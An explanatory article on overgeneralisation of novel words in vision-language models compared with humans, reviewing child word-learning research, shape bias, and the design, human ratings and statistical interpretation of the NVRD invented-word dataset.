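# Overgeneralisation of learned labels in multimodal models: where people and models stop using a name

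## How people extend a new word, and what it means for a model to extend it too far

Overgeneralisation of a learned label means using a name for things that most people, asked the same question, would not call by that name. Psychologists have long studied it in young children. Researchers now also look for it in vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text.

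Suppose a screen shows a picture of a strange object with four legs and two arms, and the caption calls it a "dax", an invented name. A second picture shows the same object with one leg missing, and most people would probably still call it a dax. As the object loses more limbs, one at a time, until little more than a trunk is left, people at some point stop accepting the name. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to people and to vision-language models (VLMs), and the models tended to keep accepting the word after people had stopped.

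Here, a label is the name that a person or model gives to what an image shows. "Dax" is a nonce word, invented so that nobody already has a meaning for it. The base image is the unaltered picture first shown with the word. A perturbation is a controlled change to that picture, such as a missing part, a new texture or added noise. The perturbation level is how many steps of the same change the experimenters have applied. The concept boundary is the region of change in which a person or model stops accepting the label.

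At any one level people either keep the label or reject it, and so does the model:

| | The model keeps the label | The model rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the label** | Agreement that the name fits | Undergeneralisation |
| **People reject the label** | Overgeneralisation | Agreement that the name no longer fits |

A model can make both errors with the same word. It might still use "dax" for the object without legs but stop using it for an object that has only turned blue.

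Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, use the two terms more broadly. They say a model undergeneralises when a change in the input, even an imperceptible one, makes it fail, and overgeneralises when it confidently makes a false prediction because it ignores a difference that matters. "False" is hard to apply to a dax, because the only standard is how people would use the word. But a photograph of a real dog is still of a dog when it is distorted past recognition, so a model that keeps "dog" may be right where people are wrong. Such a case still falls in the lower left cell of the table, because the table records only who kept the label.

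### What people do with a word they have heard once

Someone who hears "dax" once, with one object in view, learns very little about what the word means. It could name that particular object, anything of that shape, anything of that colour, or one of the object's legs. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine presented this as a general problem, in which the learner's evidence fits an unlimited number of meanings. In psychology, word learning is a problem of induction, as Halberda (2003) puts it in *The development of a word learning strategy*. Children nonetheless often guess well, and the question is what guides them.

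Much of the experimental work goes back to Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*. They had nursery-school teachers introduce "chromium" as a name for olive green during an ordinary errand, by asking each of 19 three-year-olds to bring the chromium tray, not the red one. Seven to ten days later, a research assistant showed each child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 picked olive, but so did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked odd beside the other colours. After two more encounters, ten weeks later, 10 of the 19 picked olive. The difference from the control group, under slightly more generous scoring, was still not significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.08).

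Carey and Bartlett called the quick initial step fast mapping, and they thought it covered a small fraction of what there is to learn about a word. Some children learned that olive had its own name but not what the name was. When asked for the colour, they said things like "that's a hard one". Others seemed to treat "chromium" as another word for green or brown. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, thinks the study's reputation is stronger than its result justifies, since by his reading fewer than one child in ten had linked the word to olive. He also points out that later experimenters made the task easier by teaching more explicitly, testing sooner and cutting the choice to two alternatives. This is a reasonable way to test which of two things a child takes a word to mean, but it can't show where the child would stop using the word.

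An adult who has seen only one dax hasn't had time to learn the word's limits either, and has to rely on general habits of extension. The best documented of these is the shape bias, the tendency to extend a name by shape rather than by colour, texture or size. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported it in 1988, after showing children a wooden toy they called a dax and then bringing out other toys. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, some had the same shape in a larger or smaller size, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the original in size and texture but had another shape. Asked "is this a dax?", children went by shape, and so did adults in later experiments. The bias becomes more robust between 18 and 24 months, according to Yee, Smith and Jones. Children can even put shape ahead of function.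 Maugh (1998), in *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development*, reported that they were more willing to use "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, though either of those could have worked as a comb.

The shape bias predicts that people will stop calling an object a dax sooner if its legs are removed than if it is repainted, but not how many legs it must lose. Pereira and Smith note that how to describe object shape in psychological terms is an open question, and until it is answered, it is hard to say whether an object missing a leg has kept its shape.

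In 1988, Ellen Markman and Gwyneth Wachtel described another habit, mutual exclusivity, which is a reluctance to give a second name to a thing that already has one. A listener who sees a car and an unknown gadget and hears "dax" will therefore take the gadget to be the dax. Children don't start out this way. In Halberda's experiments, 14-month-olds looked more at the familiar object, the car, on hearing the new word, and 16-month-olds were at chance. When invented names are taught for familiar things, a person or model may refuse to call a chair "dax" only because the chair already has a name. The refusal is then little evidence of where the new word's boundary lies.

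Young children also overgeneralise, for instance by saying "dog" for a cow. In 1973 Eve Clark reviewed diary records of children's early speech and found that in many of these overextensions, the misnamed thing looked like the things the word properly covers. A child who calls a cow "dog" may still see the difference and have no better word. Carey and Bartlett imagine a girl who calls wolves "dog" until she learns "wolf", and they leave open whether she then acquires a new concept or learns only that wolves have a different name. Overextension can therefore come from a broad concept or a small vocabulary, and we can't tell which from the spoken word alone.

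Psychologists disagree about where these habits come from. In *What does it take to learn a word*, Samuelson and McMurray contrast earlier theories, which credited children with knowledge and constraints specific to language, with more recent work that relies on general learning processes and richly structured input. If the recent view is right, a model trained on large numbers of pictures and sentences might pick up similar habits.

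### Why "people reject it" is a statistical statement

The limits people place on a name are less fixed than they look. William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and bowls and asked them to name each one. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) reports that they agreed about the typical drawings but disagreed widely about the intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. Context also changed the answers. Ilievski and colleagues cite Labov's finding that people may call the same cup a bowl when they think of soup and a vase when they think of flowers. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s showed that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. When Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked the same group again after a few weeks whether various items belonged to a category, the answers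 on borderline cases, such as whether a tomato is a fruit, had often changed.

This also holds for ordinary photographs, not just odd drawings. In *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024) used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographed objects, each named by about 35 people. More than 90% of the objects received more than one name, and the average was 5.7 names.

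It helps to write the human judgement as a proportion, h(ℓ), the share of people who accept the label at perturbation level ℓ. This share starts near 1 at the base image and falls as the changes accumulate, and the concept boundary is the range of ℓ over which it falls. Where h(ℓ) is close to one half, a model that keeps the label agrees with about half of people, so it would be unfair to call that an error. Overgeneralisation is clear only when h(ℓ) is low and the model still accepts the label.

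The number of people asked also matters. Suppose 60% of the population would reject a picture, and an experimenter asks three people chosen at random. The chance that at least two of them accept it, putting the picture in the wrong row of the table, is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. Such errors tend to even out over hundreds of pictures, so averages over many pictures are much more reliable than the result for any one picture. Mean ratings are also ambiguous, because a mean of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 can come from a group in which everyone is unsure or from one that splits evenly between 1 and 7.

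### Three ways to ask a model for a label

A VLM combines a vision encoder with a large language model (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*). In the usual design, the encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which a connecting layer converts into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the image and prompt as one sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To teach it "dax", experimenters put the base image and the word in the prompt. Picking up a word from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), is called in-context learning.

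Experimenters can then ask for the label in three ways. The simplest is free naming, in which they show the model the altered picture and let it supply a name. A single answer doesn't show how close the runner-up was, so Testoni and colleagues sampled each model 20 times per image, as if questioning 20 speakers, and compared the spread of names with the human spread. The best of their three models matched it only moderately. Free naming also has the weakness seen with the child and the cow. A speaker's choice of word depends on the alternatives, so a model that answers "chair" may still accept "dax" as a name for the same object.

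The experimenter can instead supply the word and measure how probable the model finds it. An invented word usually consists of several tokens t₁ to t_N, and the score that Tür and colleagues use is the average of their log probabilities, each conditional on the prompt C and on the tokens before it:

score = (1/N) × [log P(t₁ | C) + log P(t₂ | t₁, C) + … + log P(t_N | t₁ … t_{N−1}, C)]

Dividing by N keeps long words from scoring badly just because they are long. The score picks up gradual changes that never show in the model's chosen name, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which the makers of closed models don't always give. It also has no natural cut-off. A falling score means the word has become less likely, but no particular value marks the point where the model rejects it.

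The remaining method is a rating. The model receives the base image with its name and the altered image, and rates from 1 to 7 how far it agrees that the name suits both. People can answer the same question on the same scale, so this is the natural choice for comparing them directly with models. But ratings are vulnerable to yes-bias, a tendency to agree or accept whatever the image shows, and a model with a strong yes-bias will appear to have wide concepts for every name.

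### Texture, shape and the older image classifiers

Before VLMs, the comparison between human and machine labels relied largely on one experiment. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which were then the standard image classifiers. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer to give the shape of one object the surface of another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each of 1,280 such images for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same images.

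Shape bias is measured here as the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50 reached 81% after training on a version of ImageNet in which random painting styles had replaced the original textures, so its architecture was not the main cause of its low score.

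Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that style transfer carries over some local shape along with the texture, that it covers the background as well as the object and so gives the texture category more of the picture, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a heavy reliance on texture. When they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, it kept 28%, against 76% for people. More modern training raised the network's figure to 62%. People and older classifiers still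 differ in these results, but "texture" may be the wrong word to describe the difference.

VLMs fall between the two groups. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the cat-and-elephant images to a range of them as multiple-choice questions and found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. Changing only the prompt moved one model's figure between 49% and 72%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, came closer to the word-learning experiments. They told three VLMs that, say, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then asked about a yellow cube. Overall, the models went by shape more than by colour. In the word-learning tasks, this preference was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions, though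 the size of the effect varied with the model and the task. In one task with written descriptions and a single taught word, two of the three models did not extend the word at all. People readily extend a new name to things of the same shape, so this looks like undergeneralisation and is a reason not to assume that models always extend names too far.

Most of these experiments force a choice between two cues. The people who saw the elephant-skinned cat had to guess if unsure, and the VLMs had to pick a letter from a list that didn't include "neither". A model could therefore score 100% for shape and still apply "cat" to far too many things.

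## How the invented-word experiment was built

To find where people and models stop using a name, an experiment has to change the named object gradually and let them reject the name at any point. Tür and colleagues built the Novel Visual References Dataset (NVRD) to do this. It has 90 base images, each with its own invented word, and a long series of altered versions of each, 19,176 images in all.

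The researchers first trained a VLM themselves to see how tendencies such as the shape bias develop during training, but the results were largely inconclusive. They then turned to in-context learning, which they consider closer to how adults pick up a word. NVRD therefore tests how a model uses a word introduced in its prompt rather than one learned in training.

### Ninety objects and their names

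Thirty of the objects are known things, such as an axolotl, a corkscrew, a golden retriever and a chair. They get invented words too (the chair is a "blomwich"), to test whether a model will use a new word for something that already has a name.

Another thirty combine known things. Some merge two objects, such as a boar and a toaster, and others give one thing the surface of another, such as a lion covered in bird feathers.

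The last 30 objects are fully novel. For these, the researchers wrote descriptions from lists of silhouettes, materials, structures, surface details and colours. One description asked for a dome of matte coral ceramic on splayed, tapered legs, with colours running from salmon pink to olive green. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image drew all 90 objects in a realistic style on a white background.

The objects may not all be "fully novel". Another description combines a mushroom-like cap, a stout body on four legs and a tubular spout, which sounds a little like a teapot, and anyone who sees a teapot in the picture already has a name for it.

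GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the invented words, and the researchers kept those that were exactly three tokens long. Models divide words into tokens differently, so a word with three tokens in one model may have two or four in another.

### Eleven ways to change a picture

For each object and each kind of change, NVRD has a compounding sequence, in which every level starts from the picture before it:

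x₀ → x₁ → x₂ → … → x_L

Here x₀ is the base image, and L, the last level, is at most 20. There are 11 kinds of change:

| Change | What it does to the picture | Did people rate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random variation to every pixel | No |
| Scale | Shrinks the picture, which loses detail | No |
| Pixelation | Turns the picture into a mosaic of ever larger blocks | No |
| JPEG compression | Lowers the file quality, which leaves blocky marks and bands of colour | No |
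| Colour | Shifts the hues and leaves shape and texture alone | Yes |
| Texture | Blends in a version of the object with another surface, such as slime | Yes |
| Background | Fades in an unsuitable scene, such as a pub behind a humpback whale | Yes |
| Style | Makes the drawing cruder until the page is almost blank | Yes |
| Shape deformation | Twists, melts or fractures the outline | Yes |
| Part addition | Attaches another large limb or other part | Yes |
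| Part removal | Erases one more part | Yes |

Ordinary software can make the changes from noise through colour. The others need an image generator, either Gemini 3 Pro Image or the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The researchers chose changes that earlier work had linked to recognition. For instance, image classifiers can use the background as a shortcut, and people use an object's parts to recognise it.

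Texture and background don't follow the compounding rule. For texture, the generator makes a single fully altered picture, and software mixes it with the original:

x_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/20) × x₀ + (ℓ/20) × x_textured

At level 10, every pixel is an even mix of the two pictures, so a retriever blended with slime looks like a double exposure rather than a dog half covered in slime. The background sequence fades in a scene in a similar way and places the unaltered object on top.

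The style sequence follows a fixed list of 20 descriptions. Level 5 is an illustration in flat colours, level 10 a crude drawing in two or three colours, level 15 a single brushstroke or blob, and level 20 an essentially blank white image. Level 20 shows nothing to name, so refusing the word there is about as close as any response in NVRD comes to being correct.

The levels don't measure equal amounts of change, either. Each noise level keeps all the earlier noise, and the amount added grows linearly. If level ℓ adds noise with a standard deviation of ℓσ, the total is √(1² + 2² + … + 10²) × σ, or about 20σ, after ten levels and about 54σ after 20. Level 10 of one type of change also isn't equivalent to level 10 of another. If people tolerate ten levels of colour change but not ten levels of part removal, this partly reflects how drastic the researchers made each step. Comparing people and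 models on the same picture avoids this problem.

Changing 90 objects in 11 ways, at 20 levels each, would produce 19,800 altered images. NVRD has about 600 fewer, mainly because some sequences end early. Style changes reach their limit after about 16.3 levels on average, and part removal after about 16.

### One dog, one part at a time

In the golden retriever's part-removal sequence, for example, GPT-4o mini first lists the parts an editor could remove, including the paws and legs, ears, nose, eyes, tail and torso. An image generator then receives the picture with an instruction to erase one part, leave a visible gap and keep everything else unchanged.

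Suppose the part is the left front leg. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM used as an automatic judge, compares the new picture with the old one to check that the leg is gone and that nothing else, such as coat colour, has changed. If the edit fails, the judge writes a more specific instruction and the generator tries again, up to ten times. Once the judge accepts the three-legged retriever, that picture becomes the starting point for level 2.

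Every five levels, and again at the end, Gemini 2.5 Flash checks the whole sequence. It flags pictures that have drifted back towards the original and runs of three or more that look the same, and the generator redoes them. Gemini then scores each picture from 0 to 100 for how intact the dog is, and the researchers use the scores to remove near-duplicates. If fewer than ten levels remain, they generate new pictures to fill the widest gaps. After this cleaning, the dog at level 8 may not be missing exactly eight parts.

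The order of removal isn't clear. According to the paper, the lists put the most significant parts last, but the prompt in its appendix specifies the most prominent parts first. A retriever that loses its legs and head early will stop looking like a dog much sooner than one that loses its whiskers and toes first. We therefore can't infer how many parts people need to see from the level at which they give up the name.

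The researchers also checked 100 pairs of neighbouring levels by hand and found 18 faulty. In some, the edit hadn't worked; in others, it had also changed something else, for instance by adding a part while removing another. With only 100 checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%. In a compounding sequence, later pictures can inherit earlier faults. If each step independently has an 18% chance of going wrong, about one ten-step sequence in seven will have no faults (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14).

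This weakens conclusions about which kind of change matters most, because a picture late in the part-removal sequence may also have a different shape or an extra limb. It affects the comparison between people and models less, since both rated the same pictures with the same faults.

Fully novel objects were also easier to alter with the generators than familiar ones. Tür and colleagues suspect that the generators tend to preserve the usual form of objects in their training data. A chair at level 10 may therefore have changed less than a novel object at level 10, and people might keep using its name longer for that reason alone. Any comparison between known and novel objects has to allow for this.

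### Three tasks for the models

The researchers tested five VLMs. Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B and Molmo-2 8B are open models, which anyone can download and run, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are closed. All five accept several images in one prompt, which the tasks require.

**Naming.** The model receives six images. One is the base image, with a caption such as "This image shows blomwich". Four are distractors with one-word captions. The last is always the altered image, with a caption for the model to complete: "This image is best described by the reference:". The researchers chose the distractors by using CLIP, a model that turns similar images into similar lists of numbers, to find the four images most similar to the base image in a pool of 20,000.

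To answer "blomwich", the model has to connect the altered object with the right example and then prefer the new word to any familiar one. The distractors make this harder. When the researchers chose them at random or by colour, Qwen2-VL used the new words 6–10% more often.

**Probability.** The model receives the same six images, but the researchers complete the last caption with the nonce word and score that word by its average log probability per token, as described earlier. For comparison, they also score the object's ordinary name, such as "chair", or both names if the object is composed. This comparison isn't possible for fully novel objects because they have no ordinary name.

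Dividing a word's log probability by its number of tokens can misrank two words of different lengths. Suppose a model assigns the first token of "blomwich" a probability of 0.05 and, once the word has begun, assigns each of the other two tokens 0.99. The whole word has a probability of about 0.049, and its score is (log 0.05 + 2 × log 0.99)/3, or about −1.01. If "chair" is a single token with a probability of 0.3, its score is log 0.3, or about −1.20. "Blomwich" gets the better score, although the model is about six times as likely to produce "chair". The score is therefore safer for following one word along a sequence than for comparing two words.

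The ordinary name is also supposed to guard against copying. Tür and colleagues argue that a model that merely continued from its prompt would give both words about the same probability. That is doubtful unless both words are in the prompt. The distractors for a retriever may well be other dogs captioned "dog", but if no distractor is captioned with the ordinary name, the model can copy only the nonce word.

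The probability task works only with the three open models. The researchers put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the scores show how a model's preference for the word changes along a sequence, but not how probable the word was to begin with.

The **rating** task has no distractors. The model sees the base image with the caption "Let's call the object in this image 'blomwich'" and then the altered image. It answers "Could both of these images be called 'blomwich'?" with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). People answered the same question, so this task provides the direct evidence that models keep using a word after people stop.

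The rating question is worded leniently. The paper's title is about whether you *would* still call this a dax, but the rating question is about whether you *could*. Someone might agree that a dog without legs or a head could be called a blomwich, but never call it that themselves. People and models got the same question, so the wording explains a gap between them only if they understood "could" differently.

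The prompt also never shows anything that is *not* a blomwich. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) instead gives VLMs one positive example of a new concept and a few negative ones that help to identify it. Each problem uses synthetic images, with two test items that fit the concept and six that don't. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%, no better than guessing. The experimenters fixed the right answers in advance, whereas NVRD leaves the boundary to its human participants, so that boundary depends heavily on who they were and what they saw.

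### Thirty people and 2,400 ratings

The participants were 30 adults from Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid volunteers. All were native English speakers living in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Ireland. Each person rated 80 pairs of images, and three people rated each of the 800 pairs, giving 2,400 ratings. Each pair showed the base image on the left and the altered image on the right, along with the invented word.

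The pairs cover seven of the 11 changes, at eight levels each. For the other four (noise, scale, pixelation and JPEG compression), NVRD can show how models respond but not whether people would have stopped using the name sooner. If the pairs were spread evenly, each combination of change and level had about 14 pairs and 43 ratings, enough for a reasonable average. Splitting these by kind of object (known, novel and two sorts of composed object) leaves only three or four pairs in each group, so comparisons between kinds of object at a particular change and level are much less certain.

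Participants took 6 minutes and 47 seconds on average, or less than five seconds a pair, so their answers are first impressions. The researchers included five attention checks with unrelated pictures to catch anyone who was clicking without looking. Participants had to answer "disagree" or "strongly disagree" to pass a check, and everyone passed all five.

The researchers report a reliability of 0.80, using a measure called ICC(2,k). It estimates how much of the variation in the average ratings comes from real differences between the pairs, as opposed to differences between raters and chance:

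ICC(2,k) = V_pairs / (V_pairs + (V_raters + V_error)/k)

Each V is a variance, and k is the number of ratings per pair, here three. The average of three ratings is fairly reliable, at 0.80, which implies a reliability of only about 0.57 for one person's rating. The wide range of pictures also raises the 0.80 figure, because people easily agree that a barely altered chair is still a blomwich and that a blob isn't. Agreement could be considerably lower near the concept boundary, where it matters most.

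People and models also rated the pairs under different conditions. Each participant saw dozens of pairs in a row and could adjust to the range, using low numbers for the worst damage and high numbers for the mildest. The attention checks also gave participants clear examples of a "no". The models saw each pair on its own. Some of the gap in the ratings could therefore come from how people and models used the scale rather than from what they took the word to mean. One way to test this would be to show a model a series of pairs in one prompt, including a few unrelated ones, and see whether its ratings fell.

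The human participants were all native English speakers, so it is also unclear how far their results extend beyond English-speaking adults. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) notes that bilingual children generally show weaker mutual exclusivity than monolingual children, though the overall picture is unclear. People with other language backgrounds might accept "blomwich" for a chair more readily.

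### Gemini as judge and test subject

Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to build the dataset and was then one of the five models tested. As the judge, it had to detect each edit before a picture could pass. It also scored how intact the object remained, which is similar to the ratings collected in the experiment, and those scores helped to decide which pictures stayed in a sequence. Its ratings may therefore fall from level to level partly because the researchers had selected pictures for which its scores fell. This would make Gemini look more sensitive to the changes than it is, so it can't explain why a model would apply a name too broadly, but it is a reason for caution when ranking Gemini against the other models. GPT-4o mini had a smaller role in building the dataset and only wrote the lists of parts.

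None of the five models was among the strongest of late 2026. Qwen2-VL, Idefics-3 and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and researchers have since moved on to their successors. For example, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes the later Qwen3-VL 8B. Tür and colleagues released code with a setting for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which is about nine times the size of the open models they tested, but their paper reports no results for it.

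The user adadtur uploaded a public copy of the images, *nvrd*, to the Hugging Face website. It stores each altered picture with its original and the kind and level of change. The human ratings come with the code, so anyone can give a newer model the same pairs and compare its answers with those of the 30 people.

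## What people rejected and the models accepted

A model can overgeneralise a new word only if it has learned the word. In the naming task, that depended heavily on the object. All five models used the nonce words least for the 30 known objects and most for the 30 fully novel ones. The composed objects came in between, and models used the nonce words slightly more for a familiar shape with a strange surface, such as the feathered lion, than for a merger of two shapes, such as the boar and toaster.

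Gemini 2.5 Flash used the new words most often overall. GPT-4o mini was particularly likely to use ordinary names instead, so after a prompt that called a chair a "blomwich", it would still tend to answer "chair".

Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, and the models do seem to avoid giving a chair a second name. But the prompt may be partly responsible. If a retriever's distractors include dogs captioned "dog", the prompt contains an ordinary name that fits the retriever as well as the invented one. A coral dome on splayed legs is unlikely to have a distractor whose caption fits it. Qwen2-VL's gain with less similar distractors doesn't rule this out or confirm it, because the gain is an average over all kinds of object. A better test would be to remove every dog from the retriever's distractors and see whether the models still answered "dog".

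Models that adopted a new word tended to keep using it, though less often as the changes accumulated. The rate stayed nearly constant for Idefics-3 and Molmo-2.

The nonce word still became less likely in all three open models as the level rose. The drop was steepest for Qwen2-VL on part removal, where the word's score fell by 0.8 standard deviations. For known objects, the score started low and stayed flat, so it reveals little about any boundary. The decline was clearer for merged shapes than for familiar shapes with a strange surface.

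Only the models' ratings can be compared with people's, and a model's ratings don't always match its naming. The rank correlation between ratings and naming was 0.86 for Gemini, but only 0.35 to 0.45 for the open models and 0.29 for GPT-4o mini. Tür and colleagues see this as a practical problem because a model that accepts a user's new word but rarely uses it is an inconsistent conversation partner.

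### What lowered the ratings

People's ratings fell fastest when objects gained or lost parts, followed by when their shapes were deformed and then when they were drawn more crudely. The models' ratings followed the same order, and even the first step of a change to parts or shape lowered them to about 6 out of 7. Colour hardly mattered, and most models' ratings stayed close to 7 however far the hues shifted. The exception was Molmo-2, which rated recoloured objects below 5. Texture affected the ratings of Molmo-2 and GPT-4o mini, though less than shape did.

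This agrees with the shape bias that Gavrikov and colleagues found with the cat-and-elephant images. But the notes that Tür and colleagues published with their code describe all the models as relying too much on surface features. That is hard to reconcile with ratings that barely change with colour, and the paper's results are the better guide.

People's and models' ratings diverge later in the sequences. By level 10 of both part removal and shape deformation, people's average rating was below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models were still between 4 ("neutral") and 6 ("agree"). For texture and colour, people and models stayed close. Overall, people's ratings were the lowest and varied more, while the models' ratings, especially those of the open models, clustered near the top of the scale.

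How firmly do these averages show that people rejected the word and models accepted it? Take the human side first, and let p be the share of ratings that are 5 or higher, meaning at least mild agreement. The average is lowest for a given p if everyone who agrees picks 5 and everyone else picks 1, which gives

lowest possible mean = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

This is below 3 only if p is below one half, so an average under 3 means that most people did not agree.

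The same reasoning gives a weaker result for the models. An average of 6 requires at least two thirds of the ratings to be 5 or higher, because even if every agreeing answer is 7 and every other answer is 4, the mean is only 4 + 3p, where p is the share of agreeing answers. It is therefore fair to say that a model averaging near 6 accepted the word. An average near 4 shows only that the model did not reject the word, since a model that answered "neutral" every time would average 4.

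The models stopped accepting the word once enough parts had been removed. Tür and colleagues report model ratings between 1 and 2 at the strongest levels of part removal. In that sequence, the models seem to overgeneralise by dropping the word later than people do.

### How a high correlation and a wide gap fit together

Tür and colleagues also report that people and models "strongly correlate". They averaged the human ratings and each model's ratings for each of the seven kinds of change at each of the eight levels, which gives 56 pairs of averages per model. The rank correlation across these pairs ranged from 0.742 for Idefics-3 to 0.915 for GPT-4o mini.

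Spearman's rho ignores the ratings themselves and compares only their order. With n items and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's rank in one set and its rank in the other. Suppose people and a model rate four levels of the same change as follows:

| Level | People | Model | Rank in both sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 1st | 0.3 |
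| 2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 2nd | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3rd | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4th | 2.6 |

Every d is zero, so ρ is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the model's ratings are 1.65 points higher on average. If we count any rating above 4 as acceptance, people accept two of the images and the model accepts all four.

Something similar happens with real ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two language models with human raters as judges of text. The models' rank correlations with people were similar, at 0.258 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.303 for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average and Qwen's about 9.5. This average difference, or signed bias, has to be calculated separately because rank correlation doesn't measure it.

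There is a less interesting explanation for a gap of this kind, which is that models use the numbers differently. Imagine a model that agrees with people entirely about what a blomwich is but uses only the upper half of the scale:

model's rating = 7 − ½ × (7 − people's rating)

This model rates a recoloured object 6.9 where people rate it 6.8, and an object without its parts 4.9 where people rate it 2.8. It would agree closely with people on colour and differ by about two points on part removal, which is roughly the pattern in NVRD, even though the word covers the same things for both. A gap for shape but not for colour therefore isn't strong evidence against this explanation, because only changes to shape lower people's ratings enough for a squeezed scale to show.

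Language models do use only a narrow part of a rating scale in other settings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), several models scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 10. The preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

The way NVRD records a model's rating may add to the gap. It uses greedy decoding, which always gives the most probable response. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 6, 0.3 to 4 and 0.2 to 2, the recorded rating is 6, although the probability-weighted average is 4.6. The human rating is an average over three people, so it includes any who disagreed. Using the weighted average for models would make the comparison fairer, and could narrow the gap if the models' less probable ratings tend to be lower than the recorded one.

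The gap can mislead users whatever its cause. Someone who asks whether the damaged object could still be called a blomwich, and gets a 6, has been told yes. But the cause affects what we can conclude about the model's concept, because a model that uses only part of the rating scale, or is biased towards yes, could give the same ratings as one with a wide concept.

### Eight points at a time

The 56 averages also combine agreement about which changes matter, for instance that losing legs matters more than changing colour, with agreement about how the rating should fall from one level to the next within the same kind of change. The second kind of agreement bears more directly on where people and models stop using a name, but the evidence for it is poor for some models.

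| Model | All 56 averages | Highest for one kind of change | Lowest for one kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-3 8B | 0.742 | 0.833 (style) | apparently −0.521 (colour) |
| Molmo-2 8B | 0.771 | 0.988 (colour) | 0.635 (shape deformation) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.812 | 0.802 (part addition) | apparently −0.481 (colour) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.905 | 0.881 (style) | apparently −0.253 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.915 | 0.970 (colour) | 0.248 |

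Each correlation for one kind of change is based on only eight data points, one per level. With eight points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at p < 0.05, and only 16 of the 35 do. Even a significant correlation doesn't show that two series fall by similar amounts, because ρ is 1 whenever both fall steadily from level to level, even if one drops by five points and the other by half a point.

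For Idefics-3, five of the seven correlations are about 0.5 or lower, and the one for part addition is 0.012. Its overall correlation of 0.742 therefore comes largely from differences between kinds of change. GPT-4o mini does much better, with correlations of 0.717 or higher for every kind of change except background.

The negative ρ values probably mean very little. If a model rates recoloured objects at 6.90, 6.92, 6.94 and 6.96 while people give them 6.6, 6.5, 6.4 and 6.3, ρ is −1, although the ratings never differ by more than 0.66 points and both accept the word. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same problem with a language model and human experts who both scored near the top of a scale, leaving little variation to rank. Colour and background changes had almost no effect on most models in NVRD, so chance differences could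 easily determine the order of their ratings.

Molmo-2 shows the opposite problem. It has the highest correlation in the table on colour, 0.988, but is also the only model whose ratings of recoloured objects fell below 5. If people's ratings stayed near the top, as Tür and colleagues suggest by describing people and models as closely aligned on colour, then Molmo-2 ranked the levels almost exactly as people did but was too strict about all but the mildest. That would be a step towards undergeneralisation, which ρ can't detect any better than it detects overgeneralisation.

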